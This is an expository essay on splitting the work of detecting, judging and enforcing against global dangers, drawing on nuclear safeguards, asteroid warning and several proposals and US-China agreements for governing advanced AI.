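Foreseeing a danger, deciding what to do and enforcing the decision are separate tasks, and different bodies can do them. When a hurricane approaches Florida, federal forecasters predict its path, county officials order people to leave, and the police close roads. People would resist a world government partly because it would hold every power at once, with its inspectors, judges and soldiers all answering to the same leaders.

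Splitting the work limits the damage any one body can do. For example, a mistaken or corrupt forecaster cannot evacuate a city alone. But the whole effort can fail if one body doesn't do its part.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The most developed international example is nuclear safeguards, which check that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Inspectors look for violations, national intelligence services send them tips, a board of governments judges the findings, and the Security Council can impose penalties.

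NPT members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. The inspectors count fuel, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a first bomb. They aim to detect a loss of that size within a month if the material is almost ready to use in a weapon, and within a year if it would need enriching first.

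Counting declared material did not reveal Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, because Iraq had not declared it. Since 1997, countries have been able to accept an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit other places at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but the agreement is voluntary.

If the inspectors think a government has broken its agreement, they report this to the agency's board of 35 governments. The board can find the government in breach by a simple majority, and no member can veto the decision. The board then reports the case to the Security Council, where five members have a veto.

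A government can more easily admit inspectors who have no power to punish it. Inspectors are also freer to report what they find if another body decides whether it justifies sanctions.

North Korea's case tested the whole system in 1992 and 1993. The country had declared separating about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors analyzed samples from the plant and found that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. American satellite pictures showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold the waste. In February 1993 agency officials showed the pictures to the board, which demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, then gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

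The board reported the case to the Security Council in April. China opposed sanctions, and in May the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, after talks with the United States. The next year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors, and that deal held until 2002. The inspectors and the board had done their jobs quite well, but a deal with one powerful country achieved more than the Security Council did.

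### What inspectors gain from spies

The IAEA has no spies, so it depends on governments to tell it about many secret sites. When it assessed Iran's past weapons research in 2011, it used information from more than ten countries.

Governments choose what intelligence to share with international inspectors and when. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. The United States did not brief the IAEA on its evidence that the building was a reactor until April 2008, by which time Syria had demolished the ruins and put up another building. Inspectors still found particles of processed uranium there, but they could have learned far more if they had received the evidence before the attack.

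The evidence can also be false. In February 2003 American officials gave the IAEA letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Agency staff quickly established that the letters were forged. One carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. The agency's director reported the forgery to the Security Council on 7 March. The invasion of Iraq still began two weeks later, but the episode shows a benefit of dividing the work, because people outside the intelligence services caught a mistake that those services had let through.

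Accepting intelligence also makes it harder for inspectors to be neutral, because the governments with the best spies largely decide which countries come under suspicion. Sources need protection, so accused countries may not get to examine the evidence. In 2008 the IAEA said it was not authorised to give Iran copies of much of the material against it. A leaked American cable from 2009 reported that the agency's incoming director, Yukiya Amano, considered himself "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions, which gave Iran a strong argument that the agency was biased.

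Inspectors can partly solve this by using tips only to decide where to look, and basing their findings on samples and records they can check themselves. They should also refuse to pass anything back to the governments that send tips, since the American eavesdropping in Iraq discredited a whole inspection team. These rules can protect the findings, but they cannot correct bias in the choice of targets, because no government is likely to send in tips about its own secret sites or those of its closest allies.

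### Asteroid warning

Governments have less reason to hide what they know about asteroids. Rhodes and Kemp describe simple, mostly technical arrangements. A network of observatories tracks asteroids and issues warnings, while a separate group of space agencies plans how to deflect one. Both report to a UN committee that any member state can join. Only agencies able to contribute to a space mission can belong to the planning group, but the committee's recommendations go to the General Assembly, where every country can discuss them.

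The system handled an alarm in 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. On 29 January the network issued a notice because the chance of the asteroid hitting the Earth in 2032 had passed 1 per cent, a threshold the astronomers had set years before. The estimate rose to about 3 per cent in February, then fell almost to zero as more observations came in. Astronomers published their figures throughout. The false alarm did little harm because they responded by pointing more telescopes at the asteroid.

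Interests would clash much more if somebody had to deflect an asteroid. A mission that only partly succeeded might move the point of impact from one country to another, so whoever launched it could be choosing who died. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a country able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. In 2022 NASA showed that a spacecraft could change an asteroid's orbit by hitting it. The planning group can recommend a mission, but no international body has clear authority to order or forbid one.

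Rhodes and Kemp also worry about a major partner withdrawing. American money pays for much of the search, so the system could fail if the United States cut its funding, even though almost nobody opposes the system.

### Proposals for AI

Several researchers have proposed similar divisions of work for AI. An early and influential proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), was written by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It argued that national rules would not be enough, because AI products and their harms cross borders and because governments fear that strict rules would put them behind their rivals. It listed eight jobs that might need international action, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips, and grouped them under four possible institutions.

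A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, as the UN's climate panel does and its scientific panel on AI now tries to do. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together, as CERN does, and give them computers and access to AI models for their research.

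Ho and colleagues acknowledged several problems with their proposals. Politics could distort the commission's work, and standards might not keep up with the technology. The collaborative would spread systems that people could misuse. The safety project might not get access to companies' best models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them most. The proposals also left open how to make an unwilling great power take part.

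Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies building artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. Foreigners would then share in the profits and have some say, which would give them less reason to fear or sabotage the project. Company law already exists, so this could begin much sooner than a treaty organisation. But votes would depend on how many shares people owned, so those with no savings would have none. The host government could also seize a company once it became valuable enough, even if it had promised foreign shareholders not to.

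The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants to stop the race altogether. In 2025 its governance team drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. The coalition would also track AI chips and prohibit some research, because better methods could make a dangerous system possible below the limit.

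The team thinks that people might lose control of a superintelligence, and that rivals who don't trust each other need ways to check compliance. It admits that governments do not yet have the political will. Even if they did, a state with its own chips might refuse to join. The coalition would then have to tolerate that state's project or stop it, by force as a last resort, which could lead to preventive war.

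*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the United States might accept a joint AI project if it kept the leading role, and that sharing power with allies would still be much safer than letting one country control the technology alone. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Members voted according to their financial shares, and the American share began at 61 per cent. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. The rival satellite network did little harm, but if China responded to an American-led AI project by starting its own, that would create the race the project was meant to prevent.

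| Proposal | Who assesses | Who decides | Who enforces | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | An international panel of experts | Each government for itself | Nobody internationally | No state, in principle |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Its staff, perhaps with industry | Member governments | Mainly national regulators | States that refuse to join |
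| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Its own staff | Participating governments and companies | The collaborative, by refusing access | Countries without the skills or infrastructure to use AI |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Its researchers | Nobody, since it only does research | Nobody | States outside the project |
| Open Global Investment (Bostrom) | Companies and the host country's regulators | Company boards and shareholders, under the host's laws | The host government | People who cannot afford shares |
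| Halt on superintelligence (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | The coalition's technical staff | A coalition led by the United States and China | The coalition, by force if necessary | States that refuse to join |
| Project like Intelsat (MacAskill and Hadshar) | The project's staff | Members, mostly by size of share | The United States and its partners | China, and most poorer countries |

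The proposals that could start soonest have the least power over a government that refuses to cooperate. Only the halt on superintelligence would give an international body the means to stop a great power's project, and the United States and China would have to agree to it first.

### An agreement between two powers

The United States and China could also bypass all four candidates and negotiate directly. They lead the world in AI, so an agreement between them could cover much of the danger without a new institution.

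At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could keep either government from mistaking an intrusion by a stray AI agent for a deliberate attack.

Most details were still missing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and technical staff to do it. American companies had no general duty to report, so Washington might have nothing to pass on. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety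 talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. The second question matters because China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are closer than they sound, because two governments can coordinate without an international regulator.

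Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding, which the White House put in writing, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

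The new promise would be very hard to check. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests is only formally involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. An outside observer could not easily tell whether they had.

The United States and China kept competing during the talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries in the same week as Bessent's announcement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to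 the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

An agreement between two powers does well on some of the four standards and badly on others. Both governments have the experts and the access to judge advanced AI, and Bessent expected them to compare methods of testing models before release. But the rest of the world has no vote, and the agreement would not be neutral because each side would try to shape it to its own advantage. Its long-term prospects are also poor. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump assures Xi that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but both men will eventually leave office.

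Cold War agreements had the same weakness. Under a 1987 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

However, a deal between rivals can grow into a wider agreement. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most other countries later joined. The two powers had mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else, which helps explain both why the treaty succeeded and why many countries still find it unfair.

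### Letting everyone watch

The physicist and novelist David Brin would divide the work of monitoring much further. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can see them, including pictures from inside the police station. He thinks the cameras are coming in any case, so people should demand the power to watch those who watch them.

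Dividing the work among several bodies is the opposite of relying on a secret group, which would require the public to trust people it cannot see. It would also reduce the main danger of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, in which a few officials would watch everybody else.

Public monitoring already finds things that governments hide. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial satellite pictures to identify about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. On 30 December 2019 ProMED, an open email service for reporting outbreaks, published an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, a day before China first communicated with the World Health Organization about it. Turchin thinks decentralised monitoring is better than governments at noticing new risks, because governments adapt too slowly.

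He also says its main weakness is enforcement against people or states that insist on secrecy. China went on building its silos, and readers of the ProMED alert had no right to enter a hospital in Wuhan. Crowds also make mistakes. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly suggested that a missing student was one of the bombers. And if a germ were easy to make, cameras that showed everyone how a laboratory handled it could teach people who wanted to misuse it. Public monitoring is therefore better for finding missile silos than for keeping dangerous methods secret.

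### What division costs

When several bodies must act in sequence, each one adds a point where enforcement can fail. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the board has an 80 per cent chance of reporting it, the Security Council has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing on a penalty, and the penalty has a 50 per cent chance of working. The system will then stop only 16 per cent of violations (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Raising the inspectors' chance of detection to 95 per cent would increase this only to 19 per cent, while raising the Council's chance of agreeing to 80 per cent would increase it to about 26 per cent.

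When one body refuses to act, the work of the others can be wasted, as happened with Syria. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a bombed building in Syria had very likely been a nuclear reactor, and its board voted by 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report the country to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action.

Dividing the work also slows the response. Iranian exiles revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in August 2002, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions more than four years later, in December 2006.

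Dividing the work among several bodies can leave some dangers that none of them is responsible for. IAEA inspectors check nuclear material, while customs officers control exports. The Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Abdul Qadeer Khan had no nuclear material for the inspectors to check, and Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on such exports until 2010.

When several bodies share a job, each can blame the others if it goes badly. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, warned in March 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was unprecedented. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare an international emergency until August, and more than 11,000 people eventually died. The WHO's Geneva headquarters could blame its African office, whose director the region's governments had chosen. Both could blame the governments that had cut the WHO's budget, and those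 governments could reply that the WHO had failed to warn them.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. If two independent monitors each have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a violation, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 96 per cent. Two monitors will also raise more false alarms than one, so an alarm from only one of them should lead to another inspection rather than a punishment.

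Governments can also agree beforehand what will happen if nobody acts. The Security Council resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed any remaining party to complain that Iran was violating it. The UN's old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China could not block the decision, but they called it unlawful and refused to recognise the sanctions, and each still controlled its own trade with Iran.
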